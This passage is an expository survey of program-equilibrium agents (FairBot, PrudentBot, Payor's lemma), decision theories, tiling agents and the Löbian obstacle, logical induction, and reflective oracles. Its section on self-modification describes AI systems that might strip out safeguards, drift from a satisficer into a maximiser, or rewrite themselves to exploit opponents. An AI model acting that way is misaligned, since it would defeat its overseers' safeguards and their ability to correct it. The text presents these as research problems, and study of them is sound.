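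The reason is that □Q is a fixed point of Payor's formula. Substituting □Q for P gives □Q ↔ □(□□Q → Q), and the left-to-right direction is immediate. For the other direction, if PA proves □□Q → Q, then by rule 3 it also proves □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q. Since fixed points are unique, P must be equivalent to □Q, so the two programs make the same move against every opponent. In this setting, the advantage of Payor's lemma is an easier proof of cooperation.

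The next question in the post was whether every agent of rank 0 that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. A commenter, working with the AI model Claude, replied that this is true if the agent's formula contains no box inside another box. Up to equivalence, only four such formulas are unexploitable: ⊥, □⊥, □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ and □Q. Of these, only □Q, which is FairBot, cooperates with itself.

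With nested boxes, an agent can cooperate with itself and be unexploitable without being equivalent to FairBot. One example is P ↔ □□Q. Its row against DefectBot is C, C, D, D, so PrudentBot defects against it while cooperating with FairBot. There are therefore many fair agents, which differ in how much consistency they assume.

### Whether a Löbian agent chooses to cooperate

FairBot's definition does not mention payoffs, so two FairBots would cooperate even in a game where mutual cooperation ruined them both. On the usual picture of rational choice, Ann works out what Bob will do if she cooperates and if she defects, then picks the option with the better result. FairBot does none of this. It cooperates because a proof exists, and the proof exists because FairBot would act on it. By the same logic, two copies of the version that needs a proof in order to defect will both defect. In a comment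 on *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a 2025 post by Abram Demski, one reader wrote that if x is bad, an agent for which □x → x holds is showing "harmful fatalism", going along with destiny instead of choosing it.

The same reader offered a defence: an agent that enacts x on learning that x is provable expresses a judgement that x is good, which is what one would want if x is good. But FairBot's programmer made that judgement, having compared payoffs of 2 and 0, and wrote the rule accordingly. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot works out for itself whom to cooperate with, but the programmer has already decided that it should aim for mutual cooperation. This brings back some of the cooperation by fiat that FairBot was meant to avoid.

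PrudentBot comes closer to deliberating, because its second check concerns how the opponent treats a defector. Barasz and colleagues turned to provability because they saw the problem as being about counterfactuals, such as "what would they do if I did this". However, PrudentBot checks what its opponent would do to DefectBot rather than what the opponent would do to PrudentBot if PrudentBot defected, and the two may be quite different.

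Payor's condition looks more like a choice, since it concerns what would follow from the program's own cooperation. But it doesn't cover what would follow from defection. Payor's program therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does, even though defecting would have scored higher. The program in fact always makes the same move as FairBot. Payor later added that the constructions did seem better founded than Löb's approach, but had no good explanation of why.

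The most direct reply is to build an agent that does compare outcomes. Demski's post describes a general procedure in which the agent searches for provable consequences of each available action and takes the action with the best one. Löb's theorem can still produce cooperation between such agents, and the payoffs now affect what they choose. However, Demski notes that the results are very sensitive to the strength of the agents' proof systems. This strength can determine whether two agents cooperate, as it does when PrudentBot meets the FairBot that uses PA+1, even though intuitively it shouldn't matter much to an agent confident that both systems are sound.

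Demski also argues that Löb's theorem cannot carry over from proof to probability. A weather forecaster may be almost certain that her beliefs about tomorrow's rain are accurate and still think rain unlikely, so trusting a belief about x does not commit her to x. Payor's lemma may carry over better, and LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* gives this and the lemma's simplicity as the two reasons for interest in it. Since the proof that the two FairBots are equivalent relies on Löb's theorem, they might stop being equivalent once the players are uncertain. Demski had not yet found a decision procedure that made use of this.

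By then MIRI's researchers had long since turned to agents that assign probabilities instead of looking for proofs. According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, the new methods partly overcame the obstacle that Löb's theorem had posed to agents trusting their own reasoning. But they also lost the theorem's "silver lining", cooperation by proof, so the researchers had to look for a replacement.

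## When an agent would keep its own way of reasoning, 2013 to 2017

Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, but the same theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust its own reasoning. MIRI's researchers ran into this difficulty while asking which agents would choose not to change themselves. An AI system that can edit its own code or build a successor controls how its later decisions are made. A safeguard therefore offers little protection if the system would remove it at the first opportunity, and others can't count on the system to keep cooperating if it would rather be a different kind of agent.

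### Consistent, stable and good

An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of building a successor that reasons as it does. It is reflectively stable in some respect if it will only build successors, or modify itself into agents, that think similarly in that respect. In *Reflective stability*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough. If the threshold is 10, a satisficer that expects 12 from building another satisficer will approve, so it is reflectively consistent. But if it expects 50 from building a maximiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, it may approve of that too. It is therefore not reflectively stable, and someone who chose a satisficer for its limited aims could end up with a maximiser.

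Yudkowsky's example of a stable agent is one that values only paperclips. It builds only other paperclip maximisers, because a successor with any other goal would make fewer paperclips. Few people would call this agent good, and its stability makes it worse, because it will never give up its goal on its own.

An agent can also be stable in one respect and unstable in another. The paperclip maximiser keeps its goal but will adopt a different decision rule if that would yield more paperclips. Games between programs that can read each other's code show that an agent can have reason to replace even a very widely accepted decision rule.

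### Rewriting oneself before a game

Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann's expected payoff is 3q − p, where p is her probability of cooperating and q is Bob's. When Ann moves, she cannot cause q to change, so if she follows causal decision theory, she treats q as fixed and sets p to 0.

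Suppose Ann's agent follows causal decision theory and Bob has submitted FairBot. Her agent has time to rewrite itself before FairBot reads its code.

- If it stays as it is, it will defect. FairBot can't prove that it cooperates, so FairBot defects too, and Ann gets 0.
- If it turns itself into a FairBot, Bob's program finds the proof it needs. Both cooperate, and Ann gets 2.

Rewriting the code is an ordinary cause of Bob's cooperation, so causal decision theory recommends rewriting it to follow some other rule. A causal agent in this situation therefore isn't even reflectively consistent.

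If Bob's FairBot copied a causal agent's code yesterday, rewriting that code today has no effect on Bob's move, so the agent sees no benefit in cooperating with him. The successor it would most like to build cooperates with programs that read its code from today onwards and still defects against any that read it earlier. This is an oddly partial improvement. Yudkowsky notes that people who picture causal decision theorists building something slightly saner than themselves may come to think of instability as a good thing.

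Program equilibrium looks like the opposite case because no player can get more by replacing only their own program, but a player could still switch to one that pays the same. If Ann and Bob have both submitted FairBots, each gets 2. Ann would also get 2 from a program that always cooperates, so she might switch to it, perhaps because it is shorter. Bob could then replace his FairBot with a program that always defects, which would give him 3 and leave her with −1. Like the satisficer, Ann approves of the program she has but would also accept a quite different one. Also, the designers judge whether to replace a program in a program equilibrium, whereas a reflectively stable agent would have to make that judgement itself.

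Self-modification does not always make an agent more cooperative. In the game of Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove, a player does best by playing the opposite of the opponent's move, and two Hawks do terribly. A reader commenting on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that a player who expects the opponent to give way to a program that always plays Hawk will want to become that program. If both players see this and rewrite themselves at the same moment, both play Hawk, which is the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

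### Updateless and functional decision theory

MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), gave an even simpler example against causal decision theory, in which a deterministic agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Neither move physically affects the other, so a causal agent holds its copy's move fixed and defects. Its copy does the same, and both get 0. Soares and Fallenstein object that this reasoning compares outcomes that can't occur, since the two programs logically must act alike. They wanted a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would describe how other programs would behave if a given program returned something other than what it actually returns.

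They did not have one, but they list questions it would need to answer, such as whether a program counts as a copy if it is written in another programming language, or if it does the same thing only 98% of the time. In the 98% case, if Ann may treat the match as holding whatever she does, cooperating is worth 0.98 · 2 − 0.02 · 1 = 1.94 to her, and defecting 0.02 · 3 = 0.06. A small doubt about the copy hardly affects this comparison, so her choice depends almost entirely on whether she may treat the match that way.

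The agenda's most promising candidate was updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong in 2009. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain it as taking the action that one would have wanted to commit to in advance. Let o be what the agent observes, π*(o) the action it takes in response, u its utility, and p its beliefs before it observed anything. The first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, is then

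π*(o) = the action a that maximises E_p(u | π*(o) = a).

The theory is called updateless because the expectation uses the original beliefs p even though the agent has since seen o. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ · 100 − ½ · 10 = $45. After heads, paying is a pure loss, so a causal agent refuses, while an updateless agent still pays because it evaluates the policy using its original beliefs. If the causal agent had known about the game before the toss, it would have paid for a device that forced it to hand over the $10.

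*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* objects that an updateless agent gives up some benefits of learning in exchange for strategic benefits. Demski and colleagues consider a variant in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them and pay unless heads has a probability above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. An updateless agent thus uses its evidence to the extent that the predictor does, but it has to know which kind of predictor it faces.

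Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out a related theory, functional decision theory, in 2017. A functional agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. For each possible output, it considers what would happen if the function gave that output wherever it is computed. When the agent plays its own copy, this makes q equal to p, so it cooperates. It does so because the same function produces both moves, whereas Hofstadter's superrational players cooperated because both were rational. A functional or updateless agent would also cooperate with Bob's FairBot without rewriting itself, provided that FairBot can prove that the agent will cooperate.

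Defenders of causal decision theory draw a different lesson from these cases. By the time Ann's agent moves, Bob's program has already read the code, and whatever it decided, Ann gains 1 by defecting. On their view, FairBot rewards agents for having a certain disposition. It can be rational to acquire an irrational disposition, for example by taking a pill that makes one impossible to blackmail, but this doesn't make the resulting acts rational. The philosopher David Lewis gave a similar answer in 1981 to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor gives a large prize only to people it expects to turn down a sure thousand dollars. He argued that causal reasoners end up poorer because the predictor reserved the prize for irrational people. Soares and Fallenstein cite evidence that updateless decision theory systematically outperforms causal decision theory, but someone who shares Lewis's view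 could accept the scores and deny that they measure rationality.

Part of the reply concerns fairness. Demski and colleagues call a decision problem fair if success depends on what the agent chooses and not on how it thinks. A game that punished agents for being written in C++ would be unfair, and so is a game against CliqueBot, which punishes a program for an extra space in its code. Any program that provably cooperates with FairBot gets 2, whichever theory it follows. A causal decision theorist can still answer that FairBot responds to a program's code, which the program's move can't change. The dispute is then about whether a decision theory should judge single acts or whole agent designs. Designs mattered more for MIRI's purposes, and the two sides agree about them to a surprising extent, since a causal decision theorist writing a program to play against FairBot would not write one that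 follows causal decision theory.

### Why an agent that relies on proofs cannot trust its copy

Even an agent with a good decision rule has to judge whether a successor will use it well. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper on the subject, an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as clever as the successor. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent must therefore reason about a cleverer successor in general terms, such as "whatever it does, it will have had a good reason". MIRI's researchers doubted that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but they thought formal proof was the best available model of such abstract reasoning.

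Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff developed the model, and MIRI workshops refined it in November 2012 and April 2013. The announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes a tiling agent as one that approves of building agents very like itself, with similar goals, which makes a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. The simplest version of such an agent ran into what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle.

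Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a clear version of the argument. Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component suggests alternatives, each with a proof, in some formal system T, that the alternative has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent takes the alternative if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. This closely resembles the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The agent's designers can easily see that it is safe, because they believe that T proves only true things and so the agent never does worse than its default in expected utility.

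Now the component suggests building a successor with the same design and the same T. Write G(a) for "action a is at least as good as the successor's default", and □ for "T proves". The agent tries to repeat its designers' argument:

1. T can prove, from the successor's code, that the successor departs from its default only to take an action a for which □G(a) holds.
2. To conclude that the successor will do no worse than its default, T needs to get from □G(a) to G(a).
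3. The agent can't predict which action the successor will take, so T must prove □G(a) → G(a) for every available action, including the terrible ones.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □G(a) → G(a) only if it also proves G(a).
5. T would therefore have to prove that every available action is at least as good as the default. If T proves only true things, it can't do this, unless the default is the worst action of all.

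The designers' argument depended on trusting T, but T can't express that trust in itself, so the agent can't use the argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Adding the trust to T as an axiom doesn't help, because T would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it would therefore be inconsistent and would prove G(a) for every action a.

Two FairBots cooperate because they have proved that they will, and this makes the proof's conclusion true. But a proof in favour of a disastrous action doesn't make that action good.

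Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to warn against treating this obstacle as a technicality and finding some way to let the agent trust its successor anyway. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later self reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Any agent that trusts its successor enough can reason this way. An agent that uses ordinary set theory lacks this trust because of the obstacle, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button at once.

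### Partial remedies

One remedy is a tower of systems. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each higher system add the axiom that whatever the system below it proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve of a successor that uses T₆. PrudentBot similarly uses PA+1 to reason about programs that search for proofs in PA. But each successor uses a weaker system than its parent, and after seven rewrites the agents reach T₀ and can't justify another rewrite.

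Fallenstein and Soares found more promise in an infinite sequence of systems in which each trusts the next one up, so the agents never run out of systems. This trust covers only statements of the form "for every time t, such and such holds", where a computer could check each instance. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" qualifies. So does a comparison of total expected rewards, if the rewards are computable and count for less the further off they are. "The button will get pressed at some time or other" does not qualify, because no check up to a particular time could refute it.

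A designer could also keep the proof checker fixed and let the system change everything else. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring self-modifying systems to supply a proof with each modification, and argues that advances in program verification and large language models make this worth revisiting. A system whose checker never changes doesn't have to decide whether to trust a new one, but it does have to decide whether to trust another system's checker when it delegates work to that system.

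Recent work on self-improving AI has mostly accepted the obstacle and worked around it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses similar self-referential constructions to derive limits on verifying a proposed modification, and groups the obstacle with those limits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor and instead accepts approximate trust over a limited period.

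### Logical induction

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested replacing proofs with probabilities. An early probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues avoided the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it was vulnerable to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems.

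Ordinary probability theory is also of little use here, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone can know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will fall into, because working it out takes too long. Ann is in the same position if she has Bob's source code but no time to trace what it does. She needs probabilities for statements whose truth or falsity follows from what she knows, but which she has not yet been able to prove or refute.

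Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at or near MIRI supplied a theory of such probabilities in 2016, which they called logical induction. It works like a betting market that runs forever:

1. Each day, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of a finite list of mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price serves as a probability.
2. Separately, a slow and reliable process publishes more and more theorems.
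3. Traders buy and sell. A trader is any program that can work out its day's trades in a reasonable time, which means a time bounded by a polynomial in the number of the day.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.
5. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits them.

The last condition relaxes a standard test of rationality, under which no bookmaker can offer someone a set of bets that together guarantee them a loss. Demski and colleagues point out that a bookmaker who knows more mathematics than the bettor can always offer such bets. Logical induction therefore requires only that the market not be easy to exploit.

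Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such prices. Each day it combines the traders' strategies and looks for prices at which the combination can make almost no profit. Such prices exist because every trader must respond to prices continuously, so the algorithm is looking for a fixed point of a continuous function. This also avoids the liar paradox. With the statement "today's price for this statement is below 0.5", buyers would make money if the price were clearly below 0.5, because the statement would be true, and sellers would make money if it were clearly above 0.5, because the statement would be false. Over time, the price of such statements approaches 0.5, much as the players of Matching Pennies end up tossing a fair coin.

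The market's trust in its own later prices has the same source. Let φ be a statement that will take a year to check, such as "Bob's program cooperates". Suppose today's price for φ, conditional on next year's price exceeding 0.9, is only 0.6. A trader could buy on that condition today and sell at a profit next year. If mispricing of this kind persisted, the trader would exploit it. So in the long run, the market's probability for φ, given that its later probability will exceed 0.9, is at least about 0.9.

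A proof-based agent could not say "if I come to believe φ, φ is probably true" about a sentence φ unless it could prove φ. A logical inductor can believe this about φ and still consider φ unlikely. It also becomes almost certain that no proof in Peano Arithmetic shorter than a given limit reaches a contradiction, even if the limit grows very quickly from day to day. It never becomes completely certain that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and does not need to be.

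### From trusting beliefs to trusting decisions

An agent may trust its later beliefs and still not want its later self to act on them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that has yet to work out some mathematical fact. It knows that it will take $10 over $5 once it learns the answer, whatever the answer is, but it may want to commit now to taking the $5, because what it does under one answer can affect how others treat it under another. In poker, similarly, a player who bets differently on strong and weak hands reveals which kind they hold. The agent would like to replace its decision theory, so it is not reflectively stable.

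The natural fix is to make the agent updateless about mathematics as well as about coins. But an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and Demski and colleagues observe that a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything because it has not yet had time to do much computation. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join the tiling research, reports a limited tiling result for decisions based on logical induction, but the result assumes that the agent already knows how its utility would depend on each action.

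*Understanding Trust* set logical induction aside for its main theorems and asked when an updateless agent with ordinary probabilities would choose not to modify itself. An agent using UDT 1.0 has one obvious reason to modify itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability g to its other choice being green, pressing green is worth 10g and pressing red 5(1 − g), so it presses red whenever g is below one third. UDT 1.1, Dai's second version, avoids this by choosing a whole policy at once, and it chooses green both times.

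For UDT 1.1, the tiling theorem is almost immediate to prove. Any policy that involves self-modification behaves outwardly like some policy that doesn't. In a fair problem, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen all its future actions isn't trusting anyone, and no realistic agent could make every choice in advance.

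Their theorem for UDT 1.0 comes closer to the aim. The agent knows only that its later choices will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, not what they will be. They assume that each self-modification changes just one response and that the agent's different choices don't conflict as they did with the buttons. They also assume that the agent values its unknown later choice at least as highly as the best choice it could name. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

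*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice falls short by at most ε, self-modification looks better to it by at most ε. For an agent that learns, the average shortfall tends to zero. This version still requires either that the agent's choices in different situations be suitably independent of one another or that the agent keep exploring its options.

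All these theorems show that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change, which is closer to Yudkowsky's consistency than to his stability. The agent could still switch if it were indifferent, as Ann could from FairBot to a program that always cooperates. The theorems also concern one agent at different times. UDT 1.1 chooses the right buttons by deciding for both occasions together, but nobody decides for both Ann and Bob unless an outsider imposes a choice on them.

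### The price of self-trust

The price of this self-trust, as Garrabrant observed in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, was the loss of cooperation by proof.

Suppose that Ann's and Bob's programs each cooperate with exactly the probability they assign to the other cooperating. If both assign the same probability, whether 1, 0 or 0.37, both predictions are correct. Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, but nothing here gives either program a reason to expect cooperation. Trusting their later beliefs doesn't help, because two programs that start out expecting defection will be right every time. A logical inductor can trust its beliefs about a statement without having to believe the statement, and for the same reason two logical inductors can trust themselves completely and never start to cooperate.

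## Reflective oracles: consistent predictions through randomness, 2015

Logical induction gives good probabilities only in the long run, which is little help to two players who meet once. Slightly earlier work at MIRI was about whether agents with unlimited computing power could hold any consistent set of predictions about each other, leaving aside how agents with limited time could compute them. Matching Pennies shows that no such set exists if every prediction has to be definite, but Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that allowing some answers to be random makes consistent predictions possible.

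The idea went through several versions. Christiano recalled discussing one with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and working it out with Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop. Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014) gave a similar construction in the language of set theory, inspired partly by how game theory avoids contradiction by letting players randomise. Christiano suggested in a comment that computer scientists would find a version about programs easier to follow, and Fallenstein rewrote it that way. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* announced the finished paper in April 2015.

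### Programs that query an oracle about each other

A probabilistic oracle machine is an ordinary program with two extra instructions. One tosses a coin that lands heads with any chosen rational probability. The other sends a query to an oracle O and gets back 0 or 1. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is the code of a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. The pair stands for the question "does M return 1 with probability above p?" Since M may itself query O, the question may be partly about O.

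Suppose that M is certain to finish and to return either 0 or 1. Write P(M = 1) for the probability that it returns 1 when it runs with O. The oracle is reflective if, for every such M and every p,

- O(M, p) = 1 with certainty whenever P(M = 1) > p, and
- O(M, p) = 0 with certainty whenever P(M = 1) < p.

If P(M = 1) is exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may return 1 with any probability. Calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query, so a table with one probability for each query describes an oracle completely. The oracle doesn't run programs, so it can't get caught in a loop of simulations. It is reflective if the table's entries are correct about programs that use that same table.

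A program can use the oracle to find another program's probabilities to any precision. *Topological truth predicates* only compared two options, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a binary search. The program uses the oracle to check whether P(M = 1) is above ½, then whether it is above ¼ or ¾, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the value to an interval of width 1/1024. If a threshold equals the true value, the oracle's answer may be random, but the search converges to the true value either way.

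Some machines never finish, and no ordinary program can always tell which. To cover them, Fallenstein and colleagues change the second condition slightly, so that O(M, p) = 0 whenever M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then return 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5. In between, it behaves as though the missing 0.2 were split between the two outputs in some fixed way, for instance so that the machine returned 1 with probability 0.4. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) uses this method of treating every machine as if it produced output. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a looser definition, which lets the oracle randomise with any probabilities anywhere in the gap.

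### A program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts

Let M be the program that queries O on (M, ½) and returns the opposite of the answer. This is the liar paradox that ruled out a device that gives definite, correct answers about programs that use it. Let x be the probability that O returns 1 on this query. Then M returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is below ½, M returns 1 more than half the time. O must then return 1 with certainty, so x is 1, which is a contradiction.
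- If x is above ½, M returns 1 less than half the time. O must then return 0 with certainty, so x is 0, another contradiction.
- If x is ½, M returns 1 exactly half the time. Neither condition applies, so O may toss a fair coin.

As Leike and colleagues point out, every reflective oracle has to answer this query with a fair coin.

Having M repeat its query to exploit the oracle's randomness doesn't produce a contradiction either. Suppose M makes the same query twice and returns 1 only if both answers are 0. It then returns 1 with probability (1 − x)². By the reasoning above, this must equal ½, so x is about 0.29. More queries don't produce a contradiction either, as long as their number is limited. The probability that M returns 1 still changes smoothly as x goes from 0 to 1, so it can't jump over the threshold.

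A program M that returns whatever the oracle answers has the reverse problem, because more than one value of x is consistent. If x is 0, M always returns 0, and if x is 1, M always returns 1, so the oracle's answer is correct either way. An x of ½ is also consistent. Reflective oracles can therefore differ, even about a program that always finishes.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

It is easy to find a consistent x for one program. A reflective oracle needs consistent answers for infinitely many programs at once, many of which query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by treating it as a fixed point:

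1. Describe a candidate by two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list gives query(M, p), the probability that the oracle returns 1 to each query. The other gives eval(M), the probability with which each machine supposedly returns 1.
2. Treat each candidate as a point in an infinite-dimensional cube, with one dimension for every query and one for every machine.
3. For each candidate, form the set of its corrections. In a correction, query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p. If the two are equal, query′(M, p) may be anything from 0 to 1.
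4. To correct eval(M), run M for a single step and look up eval for the state it has reached. If that step tosses a coin, take the average over the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's probabilities. If it queries the oracle, weight the average by the candidate's own entry for that query. If M halts, use the 0 or 1 it has returned.
5. Look for a candidate that is one of its own corrections.

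At such a fixed point, the listed answers are correct about the machines' listed probabilities, and those probabilities match how the machines behave when they use the answers. The proof checks this match for one time step, then two, and so on. If a machine M is certain to finish with 0 or 1, eval(M) must equal P(M = 1).

Kakutani's fixed point theorem, in its infinite-dimensional version, guarantees that a fixed point exists under three conditions.

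The space must be non-empty, convex and compact. Convex means that the straight line between any two candidates contains only candidates, which is true of a cube. Compact means roughly that the space includes its edges and doesn't extend to infinity, which holds here because every coordinate is between 0 and 1, inclusive.

Each candidate's set of corrections must be non-empty, convex and closed. The set meets these conditions because the rules for each coordinate either give a single number or allow a whole interval.

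Finally, if a sequence of candidates approaches some candidate, and their corrections also approach a limit, then that limit must be a correction of the limiting candidate. If eval(M) > p in the limit, then eventually eval(M) > p along the sequence too, so query′(M, p) stays at 1 from then on. The case eval(M) < p works the same way. If eval(M) = p in the limit, the rules allow whatever number the corrections approach.

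The proof needs random answers for this last case. In the liar's case, the correction to x is 1 when x is below ½ and 0 when x is above ½. The graph jumps from 1 to 0 at x = ½ and never meets the diagonal, where any fixed point would have to be. If every value from 0 to 1 is allowed at x = ½, a vertical line joins the two pieces and crosses the diagonal at ½. An oracle limited to definite answers would allow only the two ends of that line, neither of which is on the diagonal, so there would be no fixed point.

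The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and game theorists usually prove the existence of Nash equilibria with the same kind of theorem. Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, instead uses reflective oracles to derive Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the special case of Kakutani's in which each point maps to exactly one point. As Eisenstat says, this is circular as a proof of Brouwer's theorem, because the oracles' existence already depends on Kakutani's.

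Kakutani's theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point. For a limited collection of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more practical method, which turns the queries into a game. It works if the machines in the collection query the oracle only about one another, and at most a fixed number of times. Each query (M, p) becomes a player who chooses 0 or 1. The reward for choosing 0 is p, and the expected reward for choosing 1 is the probability that M returns 1. The player therefore prefers 1 exactly when a reflective oracle must return 1.

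Extra players also answer M's own calls to the oracle by copying the main players' probabilities. Each copy plays a variant of Matching Pennies against another player, which forces the copy to be accurate at equilibrium. With n queries and at most B calls by each machine, the game has n(2B + 1) players, so the liar's game has three. Any method for finding Nash equilibria will then find the oracle's answers.

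The general proof also gives the stronger result that one can fix the answers to some queries arbitrarily in advance and still fill in the rest of the table so that the oracle is reflective on all the other queries.

### An agent that makes one query

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. They assume that a probabilistic oracle machine could simulate the agent's world using the same oracle as the agent. A program W represents the agent's beliefs about this world and may toss coins to represent uncertainty. W(0) and W(1) simulate what would happen if the agent's output were replaced by action 0 or action 1 and nothing else were changed. A utility function u assigns each outcome a fraction between 0 and 1.

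The agent can't simply run W(0) and W(1) many times and compare the averages. W might contain another agent that does the same thing, and the two would simulate each other forever. Instead, the agent writes a comparison machine E:

1. Run W(1) and W(0), and let u₁ and u₀ be the utilities of the two outcomes.
2. Return 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and otherwise return 0.

E returns 1 more than half the time if action 1 is better on average, less than half the time if action 0 is better, and exactly half the time if the two are equally good. The agent makes the single query (E, ½), without ever running E, and takes whichever action the oracle returns.

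Suppose action 0 earns $20, action 1 earns $15, and utility is dollars divided by 100. Then E returns 1 with probability (0.15 − 0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.475. This is below ½, so a reflective oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare two of them, compare the better one with the next, and so on.

The paper proves that the agent is certain to take an action with the highest expected utility if and only if O is reflective on (E, ½). If both actions have the same expected utility, the oracle may choose between them at random.

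The agent makes one query and then acts, so it always finishes, and another agent can safely include it in its model of the world. Let W now contain n such agents, each with its own utility function and comparison machine, E₁, …, Eₙ. E₁ refers to the other agents' code, which refers to their comparison machines, which refer back to the first agent. Quining makes it possible to write such programs, and the oracle keeps them from looping forever.

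Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1. The main theorem is then:

**The strategies s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium if and only if O is reflective on the queries (E₁, ½), …, (Eₙ, ½).**

In an equilibrium, a player takes an action with positive probability only if no other action would be better, given what everyone else does. The single-agent result shows that an oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, ½) exactly when agent i meets this condition. The theorem applies this result to every agent at once.

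Conversely, every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs has an oracle that produces it. To construct one for an equilibrium in which each player i takes action 1 with probability sᵢ, we first fix the oracle's answers so that it returns 1 to each query (Eᵢ, ½) with probability sᵢ. By the stronger existence result, we can then choose the remaining answers reflectively. The fixed answers are also reflective by the main theorem, because the sᵢ form an equilibrium. Many oracles produce the same equilibrium, because each also has to answer queries about countless programs unrelated to the game.

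### Matching Pennies with an oracle

Ann and Bob each play heads (action 1) or tails (action 0). Ann wins if the coins match. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Ann plays heads with probability x, and Bob plays heads with probability y.

Heads is worth y to Ann and tails is worth 1 − y, so her comparison machine returns 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y. Heads is worth 1 − x to Bob and tails is worth x, so his machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x. The oracle must therefore make Ann play heads if y is above ½ and tails if y is below ½. It must make Bob play heads if x is below ½ and tails if x is above ½.

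If y is above ½, then x must be 1, so y must be 0, which is a contradiction. If y is below ½, then x must be 0, so y must be 1, which is also a contradiction. So y is ½. Then x must also be ½, because any other value would make y 0 or 1. This is a two-program version of the liar paradox, and every reflective oracle resolves it by tossing a fair coin for each player.

Bob could try to beat Ann by making her query himself and playing the opposite of the answer. He would still win only half the time, because the answer he gets from the oracle is independent of the one she gets. He can find out the probability that she plays heads, but not which side she will play.

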